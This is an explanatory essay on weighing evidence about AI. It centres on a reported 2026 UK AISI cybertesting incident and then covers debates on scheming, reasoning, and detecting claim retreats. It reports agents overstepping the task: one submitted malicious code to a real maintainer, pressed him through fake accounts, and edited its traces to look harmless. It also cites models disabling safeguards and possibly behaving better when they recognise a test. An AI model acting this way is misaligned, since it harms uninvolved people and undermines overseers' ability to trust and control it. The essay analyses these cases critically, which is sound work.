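Warnings rest on experiments and incidents as well as arguments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a striking example in August 2026. Its staff had given AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents went beyond the task in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

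The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking. The challenge was very hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible to solve legitimately. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI stated these caveats in the report and said it couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

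Even the rate within the test is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The usual 95% interval, which assumes independent runs, would be about 11% to 35%. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website and later agents found and used them. The nine runs therefore provide less information about the rate than nine separate decisions to attack would.

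In October, AISI published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, in which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the situation with simulated tools and no internet connection, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

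Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. But once about four additions had been made, it usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. Adding a section with an instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

The model also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer wasn't real. It often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a made-up world. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was finishing the assigned task.

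They then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Company | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
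| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

"Six out of eight models attacked" is true, but Mythos 5.1 counts as one of the six because it attacked in one run out of 300. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning that its tools were returning invented results.

### What it would take to claim more

People have used the incident to support several claims, and the evidence runs out at different points.

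| Claim | What supports it | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 attacked a real person's project | The record of the July test | Nothing |
| Learning that the person was real would not have stopped it | Simulated replays | Confirmation that it would ignore the same facts outside a simulation |
| Models from more than one company make such attacks | The July test and the 100 simulated challenges | Evidence from tasks other than hacking |
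| Models do this in ordinary use | Very little so far | A search of ordinary use, with the filters on |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | The incident shows one way in which safeguards can fail | Evidence about scale, future abilities and defences |

News coverage can move a reader down this table without stating anything false. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy* (2026) says that the AI continued its cyberattack even when tests flagged the risk to real people. The headline combines an attack on a real person with separate simulated replays, in which the model ignored added warnings about real people but could not reach anyone.

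Testing the fourth claim requires a count of the times a model could have attacked and didn't. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, and no others as serious. Most of those transcripts came from internal training and testing, and in many of them the model had no internet access and nothing to attack, so four in 481 million isn't the rate at which models attack when they have the opportunity. The search is still good evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked a large number of serious cases in its own records.

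Some readers have played the incident down. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when AISI had given them internet access and removed the filters. That is a reasonable comment on AISI's precautions. A bolder claim would be that the conditions explain everything and we can learn nothing about the models from the incident. The October results count against that claim, because all eight models faced the same kind of challenge and their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Willison didn't make the bolder claim, so critics shouldn't attribute it to him.

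Anthropic's first account of its own, separate incidents was also fairly reassuring. According to the news site Forkast, in July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It then investigated further and, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, found a bias in Mythos 5's reasoning similar to the one they had found. The company moved towards the more worrying account as evidence came in, instead of retreating from it.

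Researchers also disagree about whether the problem is going away. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says AISI and Anthropic differ over the cause, which could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which by the earlier formula would put its true rate below about 1% under the tested conditions. If the model behaves well because it recognises a test, that limit doesn't apply outside those conditions. AISI says it can't yet separate the two explanations. A company that advertised the drop as proof of better alignment would therefore be claiming more than AISI's results support.

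Going from the findings to a policy also requires a separate argument. Forkast reports that Ted Lieu, a US congressman, said the findings added urgency to his AI Kill Switch Act. AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, so the incident is weak evidence that people need better ways to shut AI systems down. It is stronger evidence for monitoring them properly, because the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days before anyone noticed.

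### Lessons from ape language

A year before the incident, other researchers at the same institute had criticised how scientists study AI misbehaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", which means "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasts took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were giving cues without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated begging for an orange. The evidence fitted the mundane explanation, that the apes produced signs until food arrived,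 about as well as it fitted the idea that they were combining words to make new meanings.

Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming risks mistakes such as relying on anecdotes, leaving out control conditions and using words that assume a mind behind the behaviour. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered, then let it discover that its developers wanted something different. The model sometimes disabled a safeguard. The modest claim from this result is that a model ordered to put its goal first may disable a safeguard, and the bold one is that AI systems scheme against their makers.

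Dividing the bold claim into parts makes it easier to test. It may include the claims that AI systems have goals people don't want, that they pursue those goals without instruction, that they know this and hide it, and that they understand their own training and try to influence it. The July incident supports only some of these claims.

- Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, as far as anyone can tell, though by means that nobody wanted.
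- It chose the attack without instruction.
- It deceived the maintainer, and when someone challenged its code in public it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. There is much less evidence that it tried to deceive AISI.
- There is no evidence that it tried to influence its training. In the simulated challenges, its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs.

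There is good evidence that an AI system deceived a real person to finish its task, but not that it was scheming in the full sense of the word.

Researchers who study scheming can reply that the experiment with the "at all costs" instruction came from Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), which also reported rare cases in which models schemed after receiving a goal with no such pressure. They can also reply that a single well-documented case can show that a behavior is possible, and that control conditions matter for claims about how often it happens or why. The danger comes when a paper shows only that a behavior is possible and readers remember it as showing how often the behavior happens or why.

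The October investigation is a different kind of reply because it does much of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It compares models, counts outcomes and varies how much information the model has about the maintainer. It still relies heavily on what the models wrote about their own reasoning, which Järviniemi and colleagues admit they can't verify. "Motivated reasoning" is also borrowed from human psychology, but they spell out the pattern it refers to, so a reader can check the pattern without accepting the phrase.

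The mundane explanation isn't reassuring in this case, because even if Mythos 5 had no hidden aims and was only trying to finish its work, it still sent the maintainer malicious code and lied to them.

Citing *Lessons from a Chimp* as proof that AI systems don't scheme turns it into a bold claim that the paper doesn't support. Summerfield and colleagues wrote that existing methods weren't rigorous enough for strong claims "either way", and that they wanted better research because the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

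### "It only predicts the next word"

The most familiar dismissal of AI, that a language model only predicts the next token, begins with something close to a truism. A language model produces text one token at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, a program picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. The bold claim is that such a system can't reason or plan, and some people conclude from this that it can't be dangerous. That claim depends mostly on the word "only", which suggests that nothing more complicated happens inside the model.

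Part of the truism is out of date. Developers first train a model to predict existing text, then train it further by rewarding complete answers, for example when a solution is correct or a program runs. The model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer estimates of what a human author would write next.

A basic rule of probability shows why the format tells us so little. For any text made up of the words w₁ to wₙ,

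P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Any text can be described as a series of next-word probabilities, whatever produced it. Somebody who knew a mathematician well enough could describe her next proof this way, and the description would be correct even though she thought about the proof for a month. Predicting one word at a time therefore does not limit how much work goes into each prediction.

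The rule doesn't show that models reason, either. A phone's autocomplete also predicts the next word, and nobody thinks it is planning anything. Settling the question requires evidence about what a model can do or how it does it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) provides some from Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhyming verse. Although the model produced one word at a time, it often planned ahead by choosing a rhyming word before starting the line that would end with it. When the researchers altered that internal choice, the model wrote a different line to suit.

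A critic should also check who makes the bold claim. People often use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to dismiss language models. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who argued that such models string words together without reference to meaning. But they also warned about bias, environmental costs and text that readers would wrongly trust. They thought a system could lack understanding and still do harm. The July incident supports them on that point, since Mythos 5 also writes one token at a time.

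### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Apple researchers published a more serious argument for doubting that models reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could raise gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

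Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but past a certain size both kinds failed completely. Two other results seemed particularly damaging. The reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room to write more, and giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

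The narrow finding is that certain models from early 2025, working without tools, failed at long versions of four puzzles, while the bold conclusion is that models can't reason. The paper's abstract is fairly cautious, saying that the results raise questions about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". The title is less cautious, and many more people saw it than read the text, as happened with *The Social Construction of Reality*.

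The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, appeared within days. It listed the model Claude Opus as an author and made three main points.

1. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out within the limit on their output.
2. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat for three, nobody can get six or more pairs across under the rules, so the researchers had marked models down for failing to do the impossible.
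3. When asked for a short program that would print the solution, models did well on a puzzle size that they had supposedly failed.

Lawsen later explained that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its second point is still correct and important, but its first is only partly right. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at roughly ten tokens a move, 13 discs need about 82,000 tokens, more than the models' limit of 64,000. But ten discs need only about 10,000 tokens, and the models were already failing at that size.

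A team in Spain repeated the tests more carefully in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025). Models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still ran into trouble at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve the puzzle in stages. So the collapse Apple reported on river crossings was largely a mistake in the test, but the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real.

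The real one may be better evidence about reliability than about reasoning. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly but gets one move in every 200 wrong, and a single wrong move ruins the answer.

| Discs | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

A model that is equally good at every move can still look like it suddenly collapses on longer puzzles, because each extra move is another chance to slip. This would also explain why telling the models the method didn't help, since their trouble would be in carrying it out. It doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, so it is at most part of the explanation. Marcus objected to defences of this type in June 2025, arguing that people also slip on long puzzles, but we build computers to do better than people, and an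 ordinary program solves the Tower of Hanoi without mistakes. That is a good argument against trusting a model with a thousand-step job, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason, because by that standard people couldn't either.

Later work supports the explanation based on slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues gave a small language model the method and asked it for one move at a time, taking a vote among several answers at each step. The system completed a 20-disc tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The researchers supplied the method and divided up the work, so the result isn't evidence that the model could have found the solution by itself.

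Evidence of that kind came from mathematics in 2026, when models proved results that experts had been unable to prove for decades, in some cases from a single prompt. "Models cannot reason" is no longer defensible as a description of what they can do. The narrower worry about reliability has held up better, since even the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* got at least one try wrong on about 8% of the exam's families of easy questions.

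A sceptic can still say that the proofs aren't *real* reasoning, but they should then say what a system would have to do to count as reasoning, and whether a human mathematician meets that standard for reasons other than being human. Without an answer, the claim has become a redefinition like Foucault's, and it is no longer a reason to expect AI systems to fail at a task or to be safe.

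## Detecting the pattern across many statements

A critic has to read statements made over more than a year to judge Amodei's forecast about code, and that is only one forecast. To find out whether AI companies retreat and return more often than their critics do, researchers would have to trace hundreds of claims in the same way. They would need several readers, probably some software to narrow the search, and evidence that different readers reach the same verdicts.

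### What the raters score

The unit of analysis has to be a dated sequence of statements. "The system equalled professionals on a respected public test" is unobjectionable on its own, and it can be part of a retreat and return only because of the advertisements before and after it. A researcher therefore first assembles a file for each claim, and then at least two raters score the file. The table shows a file for the invented translation company.

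| Part of the file | Entry | Question for the raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | 2 March: "now translates as well as a professional" | Did the company assert or knowingly convey that this holds for any text? |
| Challenge | 10 March: a law firm asks for evidence about contracts | Did this challenge the bold claim, and did the company know of it? |
| Reply | 14 March: the system equalled professionals on a public test | Does the whole reply defend only the modest claim? |
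| Search for a retraction | Corrections page, archived copies and interviews up to September: nothing | Would a retraction probably have turned up there? |
| Later use | September: "Why are you still paying translators?" | Is this the bold claim again, without new support? |

Raters answer yes, no or "can't tell" to each question, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a verdict. This is safer than asking for an overall impression, because a rater who already distrusts the company will tend to see a retreat in any ambiguous reply. Raters should also score each part before opening the next, so that the September slogan doesn't affect how they read the March advertisement.

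Separate scores also show where raters disagree. If two raters agree 90% of the time on each of the five tests, and disagreements on one test are unrelated to those on another, they will agree on all five for only about 59% of sequences (0.9⁵). The separate scores might show that most disagreements come from a vague definition of "new support", which the researcher can fix.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) includes a prompt that is a useful model for wording the instructions. The prompt is for an AI judge that checks claims in computer science papers, and it defines a claim as overstated if "the results support only a weaker or narrower version". It has a separate label for interpretations that the results neither confirm nor refute, and it includes a warning that authors do not provide evidence for an opinion by repeating it. Raters need the same warning for the last test, because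 a company does not support its claim by repeating it more confidently.

Where possible, raters should not know who is speaking. In *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), language models scored how far claims in machine-learning papers went beyond the papers' own evidence, first without peer reviewers' comments and then with them. After the models had seen the comments, 51.0% of the scores rose and 32.6% fell. The average rise was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reviewers may well have been right. But the claims and the evidence were the same both times, so the reviewers' criticism had changed the scores. A rater who has just read a hostile article about a company could be influenced too, with less justification.

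Replacing names with "the company" and "the product" won't disguise a famous slogan. The researcher can ask raters to guess the speaker at the end, then check whether those who guessed correctly gave harsher scores. Some questions can't be answered blind, such as whether an engineer had authority to speak for her employer, and someone other than the raters should settle those beforehand.

### Why 85% agreement can be mediocre

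Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 sequences contains a retreat and a return.

| | Second rater says yes | Second rater says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater says yes | 10 | 8 |
| First rater says no | 7 | 75 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But both say no most of the time, so they would often agree even if they were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

1. The first rater says yes to 18% of the sequences and the second to 17%.
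2. If they were guessing at those rates, both would say yes to 3.06% (0.18 × 0.17) and both would say no to 68.06% (0.82 × 0.83). Chance agreement is therefore 71.12%.
3. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could be: (0.85 − 0.7112) / (1 − 0.7112), or about 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same raters had split on 15 sequences but both said yes to 43 and both said no to 42, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.70. The lower figure reflects a real weakness, because at least one rater said yes to 25 sequences and both said yes to only 10 of those. For the other 15, the speaker could fairly complain that the verdict depended on who read the file.

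Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) had this problem because its annotators found most of the arguments valid, so it reported Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two raters in the table, AC1 is about 0.79. Since the same judgements can yield 85%, 0.79 or 0.48, researchers should publish the four numbers in the table so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

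*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) collects agreement figures from earlier projects in which people labelled fallacies. Kappa was 0.79 when annotators only had to spot personal attacks, and about 0.52 when they labelled eight fallacies in Reddit comments. A kappa of 0.48 would therefore not be unusual for this sort of work, but it is a poor basis for accusing anybody.

Helwe and colleagues also think that some disagreement is legitimate. In one of their examples, someone argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. Annotators could call this a false cause or an oversimplified one, and MAFALDA accepts either label. Some questions about a sequence also have more than one reasonable answer, such as whether a picture of an empty office conveys that workers are unnecessary. For these, recording "disputed" is better than taking a majority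 vote. Other questions, such as whether the company answered the law firm, have only one right answer.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false positives when real cases are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sequences, or 5%, contain a retreat and a return. Suppose also that a detector flags 80% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

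| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other sequences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, about 30%. Publishing the list would wrong the speakers in 95 sequences.

The detector could still save work by choosing which files people read. They would read 135 files instead of 1,000, but would miss the 10 real cases it didn't flag. If their check were as accurate as the detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, it would keep 32 real cases and about 10 false ones, so roughly 77% of the final accusations would be right. That estimate is optimistic, because an ambiguous reply that misleads the software may also mislead the person.

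A developer can also make the detector look better than it is by testing it on sequences that somebody has already called a motte-and-bailey. If 40% of those are real, the same detector flags 380 out of 1,000, and 320 of those flags (84%) are correct. A buyer who saw that figure and ran the detector on ordinary announcements would find that most of its flags were wrong.

A detector that is too unreliable to justify accusing anyone can still help estimate how common the pattern is. If it flags 13.5% of sequences, and we know that it flags 80% of real cases and 10% of the rest, the true rate is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of papers that test language models on applied tasks, reports a corrected rate for a related fault. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about "AI" as a category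 when the researchers had tested only particular models.

This works less well when the pattern is rare. If the detector wrongly flags 12% of innocent sequences instead of 10%, the same 135 flags imply a true rate of only 2.2%. If it wrongly flags 13.5%, there could be no real cases. A headline such as "AI companies do this twice as often as their critics" could therefore appear because the detector wrongly flags press releases slightly more often than campaign leaflets.

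### What fallacy detectors can do

Nobody seems to have published a validated motte-and-bailey detector. The closest research uses software to find fallacies in a single passage. Most of it reports an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for sensitivity). The detector in the example above has a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.80, which gives an F1 score of 0.43.

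The tasks vary a lot. MAFALDA contains 200 short texts, which its researchers spent about 130 hours labelling by hand with 23 types of fallacy. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to name the fallacy in seven sets of texts, without training them on those texts. A competition described in *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification* (2025) used political debates. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) used short examples from educational websites and improved GPT-4o's accuracy by giving it typical sentence patterns for each fallacy. The competition in Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) used Reddit comments and asked whether each argument was fallacious at all.

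| Work | Task | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helwe and colleagues | Fallacious or not | F1 0.63 for GPT-3.5; 0.75 for people, on 20 texts |
| Helwe and colleagues | Exact type | F1 0.14 for GPT-3.5; 0.19 for people, on 20 texts |
| Pan and colleagues | Type of fallacy | F1 for GPT-4 from 0.25 (COVID-19 news) to 0.81 (Reddit) |
| *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025* | Detection in debates, from text | F1 0.34 |
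| Papadopulos and colleagues | One of 13 types | Accuracy 73%, up from 63% without the patterns |
| Touché | Fallacious or not | F1 0.81 |

These scores don't form a record of steady progress, because the texts and the questions differ. Older scores are also a poor guide to current models. In MAFALDA, four human annotators did badly at naming the exact fallacy by the researchers' standard. Helwe and colleagues say that nobody should use such a system to flag a text as fallacious without checking it by hand.

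One system in Touché (2026) scores 0.957, but it used a second version of each text that somebody had rewritten with knowledge of the right answer. In the organisers' example, a man complains that his and his friend's Hondas broke down, and the rewritten version adds that "every single Honda ever made is exactly the same way". Companies will not provide such rewritten versions of their press releases.

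On the original text, the best system correctly identified 78.3% of the fallacies and 83.1% of the sound arguments. If it did equally well on dated sequences, which is a generous assumption, and 5% of those sequences were real cases, it would flag about 200 of every 1,000, and 39 of those flagged would be real cases.

Many fallacies share their pattern with good arguments. An appeal to authority, for example, is sensible when it cites a climatologist about the climate but fallacious when it cites a talk-show host. Singh and colleagues found that the "not fallacious" examples in four existing test sets were mostly remarks with no such pattern, so a detector could score well by recognising the pattern without checking whether the speaker had misused it. Among 183 examples, two annotators found only three sound arguments that properly matched the pattern of a fallacy.

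Singh and colleagues had a language model write sound arguments, each with the same topic and pattern as a real fallacy. A standard classifier wrongly flagged 58.9% of them, compared with 16.6% of the sound arguments in its own test set. As a control, they had the model write equally careful arguments with a different pattern. The classifier had learned to recognise patterns, since it gave 85.9% of the control arguments the label for the pattern they used and only 0.4% the label of the original fallacy.

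The problem is milder in newer general-purpose models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 24.1% of the test set's own sound arguments and 37.6% of the matched ones. When the researchers asked it only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, it wrongly flagged the test set's own arguments more often than the matched ones. The false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on how the user words the question, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure.

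A motte-and-bailey detector would face the same difficulty. It would look for a strong statement followed by a cautious one, but honest clarifications and retractions also fit that pattern, which is an example of the fallacy fork. Any test of such a detector should include sequences in which the speaker clarified, retracted, or came back with a relevant trial, written to resemble real motte-and-bailey sequences as closely as possible.

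A language model used as a rater also has to avoid being misled by the fallacy it is meant to detect. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the LoFa benchmark to test whether fallacious arguments can make a model abandon a correct answer. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly and on which it hadn't accepted a bare false claim, then presented up to three fallacious arguments. Llama-3.1-405B avoided switching to the wrong answer in 77% of cases on average, but in only 29.4% when the argument relied on equivocation. LoFa doesn't measure detection, and the models it tested are now old. But a rater that can't distinguish two senses of "professional" will mistake a retreat from one to the other for a clarification.

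None of this work follows a speaker over time. The dataset that Papadopulos and colleagues used includes "moving the goalposts", a close relative of the motte-and-bailey, but groups it under a broader class, and each example is only a few lines long. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes an Italian competition that used social media posts spanning four years, but the systems had to label each post separately.

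### Comparing two documents

Research on exaggeration is closer to this task because it compares two texts about the same finding. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, reused the hand-labelled press releases of Sumner, Bratton and their colleagues. They matched 663 releases with the abstracts of the papers and used software to classify each release's claim as weaker than, equal to or stronger than the abstract's. Their best method, trained on 100 labelled pairs and 200 sentences labelled for claim strength, reached an F1 score of about 0.47.

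That was in 2021, and James and colleagues have since built a larger system for a slightly different task, comparing the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the rest of it. They collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers and scored each for overstatement. Two experts rated 30 claims each, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. The result is encouraging, but 30 claims is a small sample of more than 10,000.

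Both methods suit hedge drift better than retreats, since they can show that a qualification disappeared between the paper and the press release. A researcher could adapt them to retreats by scoring the strength of the original claim, the reply and the later use. If the scores went from strong to weak and back to strong, a person would need to read the statements and any new evidence before making an accusation. A company that retreated and then ran a proper trial on contracts before repeating its claim would produce the same scores.

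### Challenging a speaker and watching the reply

A researcher can also create the sequence of statements by asking questions. This is hard with companies but easy with AI models, which can be prompted to defend a position hundreds of times. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) applies this approach to nine models, using 200 moral dilemmas.

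1. A model read a dilemma and gave its verdict and its reasons.
2. A judge model identified the type of argument and wrote the critical questions that go with it. For an appeal to an expert, one question might be whether the person really is an expert on the subject.
3. The first model answered the questions.
4. Two judge models scored the answers for whether the claims were believable, relevant and sufficient. They also scored whether the model had held a stable position.

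The researchers ran this separately on the reasoning that came before the verdict and on the explanation given to the user, and scored 6,778 defences in total. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned the original argument in only 2.1% of them, and far more often weakened it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least stable of the nine, hedged or weakened its position in 75% of its defences. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models "qualify rather than switch", usually without retracting anything.

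Narrowing a claim under questioning looks a lot like the first half of a motte-and-bailey, but it may be justified. Suppose a model says that you should report a colleague's mistake, then adds "if you are sure of the facts" when questioned. The added condition may be a way to avoid the objection, or it may be a correction in response to it. Henselmans and colleagues say that their method detects only that the claim became narrower, and that conceding a point can be right when the questioner can accept or reject the concession.

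Counting cautious words would also be a poor way to detect the pattern. Defences that scored poorly were about as long as good ones but contained more words like "might" and "could", about 13 per 1,000 words compared with 9. However, a detector based on that difference would penalise speakers for being honest about uncertainty.

The two judges agreed on 89.6% of their decisions about whether a defence had failed somewhere. Overall, 18.2% of defences counted as failures. If each judge failed that share, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance, and kappa would be roughly 0.65. This is better than in the worked example above, and people reviewed every disagreement. One judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also wrote the critical questions and was one of the models tested. It failed in 54.8% of its own defences, so it doesn't seem to have favoured itself much, but a cleaner study would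 use judges that weren't also being tested.

The experiment stops at the reply, so it can't detect a later return to the bold claim. A simple way to test for one would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation and without giving it any new facts, to write a short letter of advice to somebody facing the dilemma. If the letter dropped the qualification, the model would have returned to the bold claim. The request must come in the same conversation because a model that starts afresh usually has no record of the earlier concession, so repeating its first answer would show only that it is consistent.

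The researcher can send people and companies a written question. The wording should be neutral and the same for everyone, such as "What evidence supports this sentence, and does it cover contracts?", since hostile questions tend to get guarded answers. Press officers who realise they are part of a study may also answer more carefully than usual, so the replies would probably understate how often companies retreat.

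### Who gets searched and challenged

A count of documented cases reflects critics' attention as well as speakers' behaviour. Suppose two companies each respond to 10% of challenges with a retreat and a later return, but critics challenge the famous one 40 times and the obscure one 4 times. The famous company will average four cases and the obscure one 0.4. The chance of at least one case is about 99% for the first and 34% for the second, although they behave identically. Dividing the number of cases by the number of challenges removes this bias, provided the challenges were equally difficult.

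Searching creates a similar bias. A critic who spends ten hours in an opponent's archive and one in an ally's will find more returns to the bailey by the opponent. A fair comparison requires the same list of places to search and the same time limit for both, and ideally a searcher who doesn't care about the result.

Open speakers also leave more evidence. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its scaling policy, so anyone can find the date on which a promise became weaker. Critics can find much less evidence against a company that never made the promise or that quietly replaces its web pages. A company that ignores every question never retreats in a reply, so a ranking by number of retreats would place it first for honesty. The ranking should show ignored challenges alongside retreats, as well as the number of claims with too little surviving record to judge.

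The best protection is to choose the statements before knowing what they contain. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their search terms and inclusion rules in advance, collected 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that met the rules. A study of motte-and-bailey doctrines could similarly list every product announcement by 20 AI companies and every report by 20 campaign groups in one year, and draw 500 of them at random. Most would probably never have been challenged, and a collection of notorious cases could not show that.

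The researcher could then send the standard question about a random half of the claims. Suppose that six months later, speakers are still making 60% of the unchallenged bold claims but only 45% of the challenged ones. Because the researcher chose which claims to challenge at random, the question probably explains most of the difference. This result would be useful even if nobody could agree on which replies were evasive.

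Gringras and Salahshoor also decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example, because they were criticizing reporting habits across the field. This suits a study of how common a problem is, but it doesn't help the law firm, which needs to know about one particular company. The firm has to read that company's own file, and a flag from a detector is only a reason to do so.

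## Reporting rules and laws that fix a claim's meaning

If the translation company had written in March that its system matched professionals on news articles and that nobody had tested it on contracts, the law firm would have had no file to read. A speaker who states a claim's limits in the claim itself has little room to retreat later. Some companies do this voluntarily, and reporting standards and laws can push others to. A US case about software that detects AI-written text shows how much one sentence may have to change.

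### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company, sold an "AI Content Detector" to marketers, students and other writers. In October 2023 Workado claimed on its website that the tool could "predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated", and listed ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard among the AI programs whose text it could detect.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, traced the 98.3% figure to its source. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built the model behind the tool or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly online. They had used research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure described the model's performance on academic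 text. On a mix of non-academic text written by people and AI, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

People often quote the last figure as the tool's accuracy. The FTC did so in its April 2025 press release, which gave 53% as the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content". The FTC had included the qualification "AI-written" in its complaint but omitted it from the press release, a small case of hedge drift.

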